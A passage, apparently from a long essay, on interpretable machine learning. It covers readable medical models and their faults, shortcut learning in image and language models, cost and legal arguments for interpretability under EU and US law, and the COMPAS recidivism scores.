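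The chest pain effect may have another explanation. Cooper and colleagues' list of variables calls the corresponding entry pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. If the column recorded that symptom, the pain was part of the current illness, and its link with survival may have nothing to do with how quickly patients got care. Nobody can tell from the curve which explanation is right, because interpreting the curve depends on the name someone gave the column.

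In the heart-rate curve, predicted risk was high for very slow and very fast heartbeats but seemed not to vary between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The curve prompted Caruana and colleagues to check the data, and they found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range and that 91% had a rate of 0. The database apparently stored normal heart rates as 0. Cooper and colleagues had already explained, in a note to the list of variables in their 1997 paper, that it recorded both normal and missing values as zero, so a careful reader could have learned this without a model.

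Other details of the curves are harder to explain. Predicted risk jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86, and it falls after 100. Caruana and colleagues wondered whether retirement changes people's insurance and activity, and whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They thought the fall after 100 was probably due to chance, because so few patients were that old. They assumed that boosted trees contain similar jumps, which nobody investigates because nobody sees them. Readable curves therefore also create work, because someone has to find out which oddities are real.

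An expert can repair the asthma term by deleting it or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Either edit may leave part of the original effect in place, because the model also uses wheezing and the patient's number of diseases, which includes asthma. The expert also can't tell from the records how far to raise the term, because they contain no asthmatic patients who stayed at home.

Reading every curve is practical for a model with 56 terms, but some additive models are far larger. Caruana and colleagues trained one to predict which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days of leaving. It used 3,956 inputs and had more than 4,000 terms, so they examined three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk. One patient, with a predicted risk of 93%, had been an inpatient 19 times in the previous year. A doctor can easily judge whether that is a sensible reason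 to predict a high risk. But someone reading the model this way would miss a faulty term that is never among the largest for the patients checked, or one that lowers risk, like the term for asthma.

### Editing a sepsis model

Wang and colleagues describe how a physician used GAM Changer, their curve editor, on a model that predicted whether a child should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data came from 26,564 children at a large hospital. The model used 83 keywords from the notes on why the children had come in and seven measurements, including temperature and breathing rate. Its C statistic was 0.865. The physician edited the curves during a video call with three other researchers.

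The temperature curve had roughly the expected shape, with higher risk for children who were very hot or very cold, but the physician changed three parts of it:

- **A peak near 96°F.** The model gave children at 96°F a higher risk than children at 95°F, for which there is no physiological reason. The physician replaced the peak with a straight line.
- **A dip between 103 and 104°F.** The group suspected that doctors had first given these children medicine for the fever and waited to see whether it worked. Treatment for sepsis may then have started too late for the model to count it. The physician flattened the dip so that the children would not look healthier than they were.
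- **Several small dips between 104 and 105.5°F.** The physician made the curve rise throughout this range.

The physician worried that a child whose case fell into one of these dips might die, and said, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

Expert knowledge also kept the group from changing a part of the model that was right. The curve for breathing rate was lowest about five breaths per minute below the official norm for the child's age. The group concluded that the model had learned a realistic pattern, although it looks like a mistake, because the official range for adults extends to 20 breaths per minute while healthy adults take only 12 to 15.

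The hospital's records can't confirm that such edits make the model safer. If doctors delayed treatment for children with a temperature of 103.5°F, the dip fits the records, and removing it may lower the model's score on held-out children from the same hospital. More seriously, the label records whether a child was treated, not whether the child had sepsis. A child whose sepsis the doctors missed counts as healthy, and the curves would look normal even if they had missed many. When Wang and colleagues wrote, the edited model was still to be adapted for use in a large hospital, so nobody yet knew how it would affect patients.

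### Correcting the records of New York's power grid

In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, reading the models led the team to change the data more than the models. Rudin, who took part, describes the project in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The team's records included free-text repair tickets, accounts of cables going back to the 1890s and results from a new program of manhole inspections.

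On any fixed version of these data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team made much larger gains by interpreting the results, correcting the data and discarding false assumptions about how the records were produced. According to Rudin, the most accurate models were sparse and used meaningful inputs that the team had developed in the process.

The algorithms' scores differed only slightly, as in the pneumonia results. Comparing these scores could not have revealed the errors in the records, because every algorithm learned from the same records. A team using a black-box model could also have studied the repair tickets, but with fewer hints about where to start.

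### Shortcuts in models that nobody could read

People have also found serious faults in black boxes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists several, including networks that "detected" cancer from the stains that particular laboratories used. The Clever Hans of the title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

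In the most famous of these faults, an image classifier recognized horses partly by a copyright tag, as Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues reported in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag in a corner. The test pictures had it too, so the classifier's score did not reveal the fault.

Heat maps revealed this fault by highlighting the tag. The researchers then confirmed it by editing pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer reported a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier reported one. A tag is small, sharp and well away from the animal, so it is much easier to notice on a heat map than a blurred background. This may explain why heat maps helped here, although Adebayo and colleagues found that they rarely help people who don't know what shortcut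 to look for.

Looking through thousands of heat maps takes a long time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues used a program to group similar ones. A person then needs to examine only a few from each group. Delzer and Bender tested this method on small sets of images in which the shortcut almost always accompanied the answer. The method worked poorly when the images were complex or when very few of them broke the pattern, which is when a network is most likely to rely on a shortcut.

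In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, then tested it on X-rays from another hospital, in Indiana. Its C statistic fell from 0.931 on new X-rays from the first two places to 0.815 on those from Indiana.

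The likely cause was that pneumonia was much more common at one training site than the other, appearing in 34.2% of Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of NIH X-rays. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have scored 0.861 without any examination of the lungs. A network could easily do this, because one that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time. Heat maps highlighted the corners of the images, where staff place metal markers, which suggested that the network used the markers to tell the hospitals apart. When Zech and colleagues selected X-rays so that pneumonia was equally common at both training sites, the gap between those sites and Indiana disappeared.

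In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tested networks on X-rays from new hospitals and examined explanations of their predictions. Many developers had taken X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the answer. The networks did much worse at new hospitals, and the explanations pointed to features outside the lungs, such as text markers. But some shortcuts don't lower the score at a new hospital, because its images may contain them too. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that testing at new hospitals is not enough and that developers should also examine explanations before doctors use a system.

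Explanations may also help with repairs. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a network that relies on a shortcut. Those based on explanations generally worked better than the others. The most consistent method changed copies of the training images just enough to reverse the network's answer, then added them to the training data. But most methods require someone to label the images that contain the shortcut, which is often impractical. Developers also had trouble telling which repaired network was best, because the validation images included too few exceptions to the shortcut.

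### An odd habit in a language model

A shortcut in a language model's training data can be a habit of phrasing. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found such a shortcut in the data for Tulu-3, an openly published language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that translates another network's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as mentions of dogs.

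Jiang and colleagues examined Tulu-3's training data rather than the inside of the model. They had another language model read 10,000 of the training examples and recorded which of about 61,500 labeled features each text activated. They then searched for prompt features and answer features that occurred together more often than expected. Features for mathematics, lists and a typesetting code for formulas occurred together with one for "hope". Reading the examples, they found that many answers to mathematics problems included the sentence "I hope it is correct."

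Jiang and colleagues wrote new prompts to test whether Tulu-3 had learned this fault from the data. Tulu-3 used the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and a named character, and sometimes in answers to programming questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta developed from the same base model, never used it. The responses to these prompts are the main evidence about Tulu-3, and they would be just as convincing if someone had noticed the phrase by chance.

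Jiang and colleagues asked a language model to look for unexpected patterns in the data, and it missed this one. That is some evidence for sparse autoencoders, but counting repeated sentences might have found the phrase too. Tulu-3's developers had also documented that they told the model that wrote the training answers to use this format, although it is unclear whether they wanted Tulu-3 to copy it. As with the zeros in the pneumonia records, researchers found something through analysis that was already in the documentation.

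Using such features to repair a model is less reliable. Lee and colleagues report that researchers used text formatted as chat to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web pages. A developer who adjusted it could therefore fix the model's behavior in one setting and leave it unchanged in another. They also cite researchers who improved a model's performance on programming tasks that needed regular expressions, a notation for searching text, by strengthening related features.

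### The faults that readers miss

All these accounts begin with a fault that someone found. Researchers have little reason to publish an account of reading fifty curves and finding nothing wrong, and nobody counts the faults that remain in a model after people have read it. Caruana and colleagues identified three suspicious terms in the pneumonia model, but we don't know how many harmful terms it contained.

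Software engineers sometimes estimate how many faults they have missed by having two people inspect the same program separately. If one finds six faults, the other finds five, and three faults are on both lists, the program probably has about 6 × 5 / 3 = 10 faults. The inspectors have found eight between them, so about two remain. The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for everyone to see. None of the projects above used this method, although two doctors could easily read the same set of curves independently.

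The available evidence suggests that professionals often misread models. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using either an additive model or the post-hoc method SHAP. The data contained planted faults, such as missing ages that the researchers had replaced with the average. Participants often trusted the charts too readily, and some used them to explain away a suspicious pattern instead of investigating it. In a survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

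These results apply to readable models as well as black boxes, because people misread charts of additive curves too. They also help explain why the pneumonia project went well. The people who examined its model included developers of the methods and doctors who knew the disease, and they discussed a single strange rule at a meeting. A data scientist working alone with unfamiliar data has no such experts to consult.

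### Whether any of this changes practice

Organizations use explanations mainly for debugging. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organizations. Most of the organizations that used explanations gave them to their own engineers to check and debug models, rather than to the people the models affected. The interviews provide evidence of how engineers use explanations, but not of how many bugs they find or whether they would have found those bugs without explanations.

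Even without a special tool, some companies change models to suit human judgment. The seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer told Wang and colleagues that practitioners commonly alter a model's inputs or retune its settings to comply with regulations.

Interpretability researchers have begun to complain that their field has too little influence on such work. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge an interpretation by the decisions it makes possible. They call research actionable if it leads people to take an action that they would not otherwise have taken and that serves a purpose outside interpretability research, such as making a model safer. They ask how precisely a paper specifies the action and how well it has tested the benefit.

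Orgad and colleagues give several reasons for the lack of results. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Many studies use small models and artificial tasks. Most methods require access to a model's weights, which companies often keep secret. Researchers also tend to compare their methods with one another and not with simpler alternatives. When others compared methods of steering language models with such alternatives, changing the prompt or training the model further often worked better.

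The figures Orgad and colleagues cite only loosely support the complaint. Reviewers for a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability criticized 21.8% of the submitted papers as insufficiently actionable, but a paper counted even if only one reviewer made that criticism. The share might be higher among papers written for other venues. Orgad and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis that found other researchers mostly cite interpretability papers for their ideas and seldom credit them with a change to a model's training or design.

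The complaint concerns deep neural networks, so it does not directly cover scoring systems or additive models. Orgad and colleagues also acknowledge some achievements in the field. In one of their examples, researchers estimated how each training example affected a robot's behavior, removed the harmful ones, and got the best results to date with a third of the data. They agree with David Bau, another interpretability researcher, that curiosity is a good reason to study models because nobody can predict which findings will prove useful. But they want researchers to track which ones do.

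By this standard, the asthma rule was actionable because it led a team to reject its most accurate model. Nobody measured how many patients that protected, though. The sepsis edits changed a model, but their benefit was still untested. The Tulu-3 discovery produced a well-tested description of the model's behavior, but Jiang and colleagues did not retrain the model on data without the phrase.

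## Why high stakes raise the requirement

Building a readable model takes an expert's time, and reading it takes additional time. In their fifth principle, Rudin and colleagues ask for that effort only where a decision can do serious harm. The simplest argument for this limit is that the same bug does more harm in some settings than in others.

Suppose a bug spoils 500 of a model's 100,000 decisions. If the model places ads and each bad ad wastes ten cents, the bug costs $50. If the model advises on bail and each error jails someone for 30 days, the bug causes 15,000 days of detention, or about 41 years. Paying an analyst $50,000 to find the bug would cost the advertiser 1,000 times as much as the bug itself, while the court would pay $3.33 per day of detention avoided.

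Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, a flawed model costs more than the analyst and computer time needed to build an interpretable one. This is her answer to the complaint that interpretable models are slow and difficult to build.

A formula shows how far the argument goes. Let N be the number of decisions, h the harm from one error, and c the extra cost of building an interpretable model. Let e₁ be the black box's error rate and e₂ the interpretable model's, with bugs included in both. The interpretable model is worth its cost if

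N × h × (e₁ − e₂) > c

Higher stakes increase h, so the building cost c matters less, but they don't change which model makes more errors. If the interpretable model avoids the 500 errors caused by the bug but makes 3,000 others because it is 3 percentage points less accurate, using it adds 75,000 days of wrongful detention.

The calculation therefore supports more checking, but it doesn't show that reading the model is the best way to check. If reading the model and testing it on new records cost the same, the court should pay for whichever finds such a bug more often. For example, if reading finds it 60% of the time and testing finds it 80% of the time, the court should pay for testing. The experiments with planted faults did not measure both methods on the same models, so nobody yet knows the real rates.

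The people who decide how much to check a model often don't suffer from its errors. Rudin points out that a prisoner may serve years too long because of a typing error in a complicated risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. She compares such companies to the agencies that rated mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. This is a good argument for outside rules, but those rules could just as well require independent tests as interpretable models.

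### Contesting a decision, assigning blame and adding facts

One reason to want interpretability even if errors were rare is that the person affected often knows something nobody else does. Suppose the three-rule list for predicting arrests flags a 30-year-old because his record shows four prior offenses. He can object that one of them belongs to another man with the same name. With three offenses, no rule applies and the prediction changes. If he had received only a score computed from 130 answers, he could have checked the answers but wouldn't have known which mattered.

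A right to contest decisions therefore gives people a way to report bugs in their own data, but they are much less able to find bugs in the model itself. The 30-year-old can't tell whether "more than three" is the right cutoff, because he would need the records of thousands of other people to check.

Another argument concerns accountability. After a harmful decision, someone has to find out whether the cause was a typing error, a fault in the model or poor judgment by the official who used it. Rudin describes a case from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google used air-quality estimates from the company BreezoMeter. BreezoMeter's model rated the air ideal for outdoor activities, while several other models rated it dangerously bad and people reported ash on their cars. Comparing the models was enough to expose the error, but outsiders could not learn its cause because BreezoMeter's model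 was proprietary.

The law could make a company pay for any harm its model does, even if no one finds the cause. That would give the company a reason to look for bugs itself, but it would not help people who never learn that the model was wrong about them.

The last of these arguments is that decision-makers often know facts the model lacks. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a 20% risk of default, and the loan officer has just heard that the applicant lost her job. If losing a job doubles the odds of default, they rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and the risk becomes 33%. This adjustment is correct only if the model's estimate doesn't already reflect the job loss, for instance through a missing salary payment in the applicant's bank records. The officer can check this if the model is a short formula, but if it is a black box, the officer may count the job loss twice or leave it out.

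Rudin's example is COMPAS, which does not consider how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, and she suspects that many do not know this. A published list of inputs would solve that problem, even if the formula stayed secret. It is also uncertain how well people correct a model when they can see its formula. In the apartment-pricing experiments, participants who could see the formula sometimes corrected its worst mistakes less than those who could not.

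### Three exemptions

The exceptions that Rudin and colleagues allow are narrower than they first appear.

Even in a low-stakes field like advertising, the size of a single loss doesn't fully measure the stakes. A company that places a billion ads would lose $500,000 to the same ten-cent bug. A bug could also do considerable harm without anyone noticing, for example by stopping women from seeing ads for well-paid jobs.

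If a model correctly reports that a mammogram shows no lesion, there is little to explain. But Rudin and colleagues also require the model to be 100% reliable, which no test can establish. A model that makes no errors in 1,000 test cases could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or as many as 300 errors in 100,000 decisions.

Even when the stakes are high, a model may not need to be interpretable if people can verify or change its output afterwards. A specialist can redraw a wrong outline of the heart's chambers, but nobody can check whether a prediction of rearrest is right at the time of the decision. The exemption also depends on someone checking the output, and a specialist with hundreds of scans to approve may stop looking closely.

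### The case for testing instead

Someone who cares only about results could reasonably prefer a black box with a long record of good decisions to a readable model with no record. Query-based tests, which work on any model that returns a prediction, found nearly all the planted flaws in the stroke models. After deployment, staff can monitor outcomes and withdraw the model if its errors increase. On this view, spending money on trials and monitoring would protect more people than spending it on making a model readable.

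Monitoring is slow to detect a bug with a small effect, though. Suppose a model is normally wrong in 10% of cases and a new bug raises this to 10.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the staff need the outcomes of about 28,000 decisions. By then the bug has caused about 140 extra errors, or about 4,200 days in jail in the bail example. If the errors all affect one group and the staff happen to track that group separately, they will notice much sooner.

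Some outcomes are never observed. A defendant in jail can't commit the new offense that the model predicted, and an applicant who was denied a loan can't show that she would have repaid it. The pneumonia records had a related problem, because treatment had already changed who died. In such cases, someone who reads the model can suspect errors that the outcome data wouldn't reveal.

Developers can also test and monitor an interpretable model, so they do not have to choose between testing and interpretability. The case for testing is therefore an argument against using an interpretable model only when that model is less accurate.

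Another objection is that people will game a model they can read. Rudin replies that a system open to gaming was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness, people who raise their scores should become better borrowers, and publishing the formula helps everyone.

This argument is convincing for an input such as paying bills on time, but many useful inputs are correlated with the outcome without causing it. Suppose people with old cars default more often, so a lender's model uses the age of an applicant's car. An applicant who knows this might borrow money to buy a newer one, which raises her score but makes her a worse risk. The lender could drop the input, but then the model might predict less well. Publishing an input that people can't change, such as their age or past convictions, gives them nothing to exploit.

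The objection also applies to publishing a model rather than to making it interpretable. A tax office could select returns for audit using a readable formula that it shows to its inspectors but not to taxpayers. The inspectors could still debug the formula, although taxpayers would find it harder to contest the results.

Defenders of black boxes can also cite Lipton's point that human decisions, such as a judge's, are opaque too. One reply is that a judge's hidden bias affects the cases in one courtroom, while a model's bias can affect every court that uses it. Another is that developers can choose a readable form for a model, which nobody can do for a brain. Still, the law mostly requires reasons from both, so the comparison raises the question of why a model should need more than a stated reason when a judge does not.

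### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people rights against decisions that a computer makes alone. Rudin complained in 2018 that it required only an explanation, and that nobody knew whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered part of this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, which arose from a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month.

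A phone company refused a contract to an Austrian woman, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It also gave her a score, but the score showed that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the law by not explaining the assessment properly. The agency supplied nothing more, citing trade secrets.

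A court in Vienna then asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that are assigned the same value. To let her verify this, the expert also asked for a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule over twelve months. A developer would need roughly the same information to debug the model.

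The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complicated formula or a description of every step is not enough. The complexity of a model does not excuse a company from explaining it. A company that claims a trade secret must show the protected information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

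The judgment does not require an interpretable model. It suggests that a company might satisfy the law by telling people how much different data would have changed the result. A company can work this out for any black box by rerunning it with altered data, and the answer is exact for the change tested. Rudin doubts that such statements are enough for high-stakes decisions. A lender might tell an applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt, but the smallest change that matters differs from person to person. The statement also wouldn't reveal whether the lender's records wrongly show a past default.

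The words "actually applied" partly address Rudin's complaint about faithfulness, because a surrogate that reaches the same answers by a different method would not describe the procedure the company used. The judgment also implies that a readable model is not enough, since a company that sent its customers only a long formula would still have to explain it.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, while Annex I covers regulated products such as toys and lifts. Two articles bear directly on interpretability:

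- **Article 13** requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organizations that use it to interpret its output and use it properly. They must also supply instructions that cover matters such as its accuracy and limitations. The duty concerns the output, so a well-documented black box may comply.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation when an organization relies on most kinds of Annex III system for a decision that seriously affects them. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not have to use an interpretable model.

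Article 13 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and to August 2, 2028 for Annex I products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by those dates must follow the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

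Article 86 appears to have taken effect already. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives August 2, 2026 as the Act's general starting date and does not list this article among the exceptions. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk do not start until December 2027, so it is unclear how much anyone can use the right before then.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

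For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to explain adverse decisions. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the original justification that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and that applicants learn where their credit falls short.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the detailed rules, called Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal and may not simply tell applicants that their score was too low. The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. If a person made the decision, the reasons must relate to the factors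 that person reviewed.

The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. An applicant can use such a notice to correct a wrong address history, but can't learn from it how much difference the correction would make.

Even for a fully readable scoring system, the principal reason depends on the method of choosing it. The interpretation accepts two methods, and others with similar results. A lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In this invented example the pass mark is 80 and the applicant has 55 points:

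| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Amount of debt | 30 | 32 | 33 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 15 points for payment history when compared with those who just passed, but 25 points for length of residence when compared with all applicants. Both comparisons describe the model accurately, but they would lead the applicant to check different records. A black box has no such points, so the lender would have to estimate each factor's contribution with a feature attribution.

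For a few years the CFPB came close to requiring that lenders understand their models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A note added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to confirm that these explanations are accurate, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. Lenders could still use black-box models, but they were responsible for showing that their explanations were right.

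The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the CFPB as saying that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but that the agency should not enforce the guidance in the meantime. The circular only interpreted Regulation B, so lenders must still give accurate reasons.

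The agency has since amended the regulation, effective July 21, 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. One change removes the provisions that supported claims of disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others. Lenders therefore have less legal reason to look for this kind of harm, even in a model they can interpret.

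### Rules that would go further

None of these laws requires an interpretable model, but Rudin suggested a rule that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Before selling a black box, companies would have to show that no such model existed. To replace the income from trade secrets, funders could pay developers a lump sum for a model and release it to the public. Rudin acknowledged that if the rule were too broad, companies might stay out of fields where machine learning could do good.

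The rule would have no effect where the black box is even slightly more accurate, so how often it would apply depends on the unsettled evidence about accuracy. Rudin's milder alternative would cover those cases too, by requiring organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Others could then judge whether the difference justified the loss of transparency. A company could make its black box look better by comparing it with a poorly trained decision tree. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage this, but critics could expose a weak comparison only if they had the data to train a better tree.

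## Criminal justice

American courts and prisons use both secret and public risk scores, and people have found serious faults in both kinds. COMPAS has the best-known record of the secret scores.

### What outsiders can see of COMPAS

COMPAS dates from the 1990s and belongs to Equivant, formerly called Northpointe. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes its core version as two models, one for any new offense and one for violent offenses. Both draw on a questionnaire of 137 questions, including how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs. Each model returns a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. Judges consult the scores when deciding bail and sentences, and parole boards consult them when deciding release.

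The company has published the form of the calculation but not the numbers in it. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the formula for violent offenses, which amounts to

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The last three inputs are subscales, each computed from several answers. The weights and the rules for turning answers into subscales are secret. The company then converts the raw score to the 10-point scale by comparing it with scores in the local population. A defendant can therefore learn which answers count, but can't work out how a wrong answer affected the result.

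### The answer to question 19

Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when he took part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. After 26 years in prison in New York, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction and had trained service dogs for wounded veterans. In July 2016 the parole board denied him parole, citing among other things his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, which is on a separate scale from the two for new offenses. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer he wrote to, told his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

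On question 19 of the New York form, evaluators recorded whether the person appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues", and Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked yes. To find out whether this mattered, Rodríguez compared his form with those of other prisoners. One man had the same answers except for question 19. Another was reassessed with only that answer changed from yes to no, and his score fell from 8 to 1. This was in effect a test of a black box by changing one input, although Rodríguez had to rely on the prison's reassessment of someone else.

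The evaluator agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody issued a new score. Rodríguez went back to the board with the old score in January 2017, and this time the board granted parole. He left prison in mid-May, according to Wexler's New York Times article *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017).

With published weights, Rodríguez could have proved the effect of the error immediately. Anyone could also have objected that one evaluator's opinion could move a score by seven points when the form already included the official disciplinary record. But publishing the weights would not have made the prison redo the assessment, since its staff had already admitted the mistake and still not redone it.

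### How often a form contains an error

Rudin cites Wexler's account when warning about typing errors, although the evaluator's mistake was one of judgment. At the error rate of 1% used earlier, and with independent errors, the chance of at least one error on a form with n entries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Entries | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 26 | 23% |
| 130 | 73% |

The 73% figure for COMPAS overstates the problem for any one score. Rudin, Wang and Coker list the questions behind each subscale, and each score for new offenses uses only 26 of them, along with the two ages.

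Not every error changes a decision. A wrong answer about a friend's drug use may move the raw score slightly and leave the person in the same risk band. A short form has fewer errors, but each entry carries more weight. Suppose one in ten errors on the 26-entry form puts someone in the wrong band, compared with one in two on the 5-entry form. Then about 2.6% of people are in the wrong band with the long form and 2.5% with the short one. The short form's main advantage is that errors are easier to find.

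Even when a model is simple, someone still has to look for errors in the data entered into it. Rudin, Wang and Coker describe a case in California, where officials used a very simple scoring system. Somebody entered a defendant's criminal history as much shorter than it was, and he murdered a bystander while free awaiting trial.

They also found people in Florida who had long or serious criminal records but the lowest possible COMPAS score. They argue that, under the published formula, this should be impossible unless staff entered some information wrongly or left it out. They couldn't tell which had happened, or whether the scores were errors at all.

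### Three rules against a questionnaire

The three-rule CORELS list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) reports that such lists had an average accuracy of 66.5% on held-out cases from Broward County, Florida, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. The difference is too small to matter, and neither figure is impressive. In one sample of these data, 48% of people were arrested again, so predicting no arrest for everyone would have been right 52% of the time.

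Anyone reading the list can also spot an oddity. At 20, a woman with three prior offenses matches no rule, so the list predicts no arrest. At 21 she matches the second rule, and it predicts an arrest. At 24 it predicts no arrest again, although her record has not changed. A developer who thought this unreasonable could add a constraint that risk must never rise with age. COMPAS may have similar quirks, but outsiders can't check. Angelino and colleagues warn against using their lists to make policy, because the lists describe correlations and don't account for the different harms of jailing someone needlessly and releasing someone dangerous.

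In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than untrained people did. They showed each of 400 online participants short descriptions of 50 defendants from the same county. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also reported that a linear model with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS.

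Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result. Participants scored 64%, COMPAS 65% and a logistic regression 68%. But the original study had told participants after every answer whether they were right, which judges rarely learn. It had also given them only five facts about each defendant, all useful.

The algorithms did better than people when researchers changed these conditions. When the task was to predict arrests for violent crime, which only 11% of people had, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants without feedback were right only 60% of the time because they greatly overestimated the risk. But predicting no violent arrest for anyone would also have been right 89% of the time, so rankings are more informative than accuracy here. Using data from a southwestern state, Lin, Jung and colleagues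 provided ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drinking. The half of the group that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, compared with 74% for the riskiest half according to LSI-R, another standard questionnaire, and 80% according to a logistic regression.

The extra facts hardly helped the participants, but they improved the regression's ranking, so two inputs aren't always enough. A regression with 15 inputs is still readable, though a judge could not memorize it as easily as three rules.

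### A surrogate mistaken for the model

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County and concluded that the scores were biased against Black defendants. It based this partly on a regression that predicted the scores from race, age, sex and criminal history. Race had a large positive weight, and ProPublica took this to mean that being Black led to a higher score even for people of the same age and record.

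The regression was a surrogate, so it could imitate COMPAS without showing that COMPAS uses race, as in Rudin's example of a rule about race. According to Rudin, Wang and Coker, it also assumed that the score falls linearly with age.

An invented example shows how that assumption can create an apparent effect of race. Suppose a secret score depends only on age and is 9 at age 20, 3 at age 40 and 3 at age 60. There are equal numbers of people at each age, and 60% of the 20-year-olds but only 30% of the others are Black. The best straight line gives 8, 5 and 2, which is too low for the 20-year-olds. If an analyst adds race as an input, the regression gives Black people about 0.4 extra points, which makes up part of that shortfall, even though the secret score doesn't depend on race.

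Rudin, Wang and Coker looked for the true effect of age by examining the lowest scores. According to the published formula, only the two ages can lower a score, and everything else can only raise it. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to people with no record, and these scores should form a straight line. Instead the line bent, with the lowest raw score for any new offense falling by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50 and 0.021 a year after that. Either the company's description was wrong, or something else in the calculation produced the bend.

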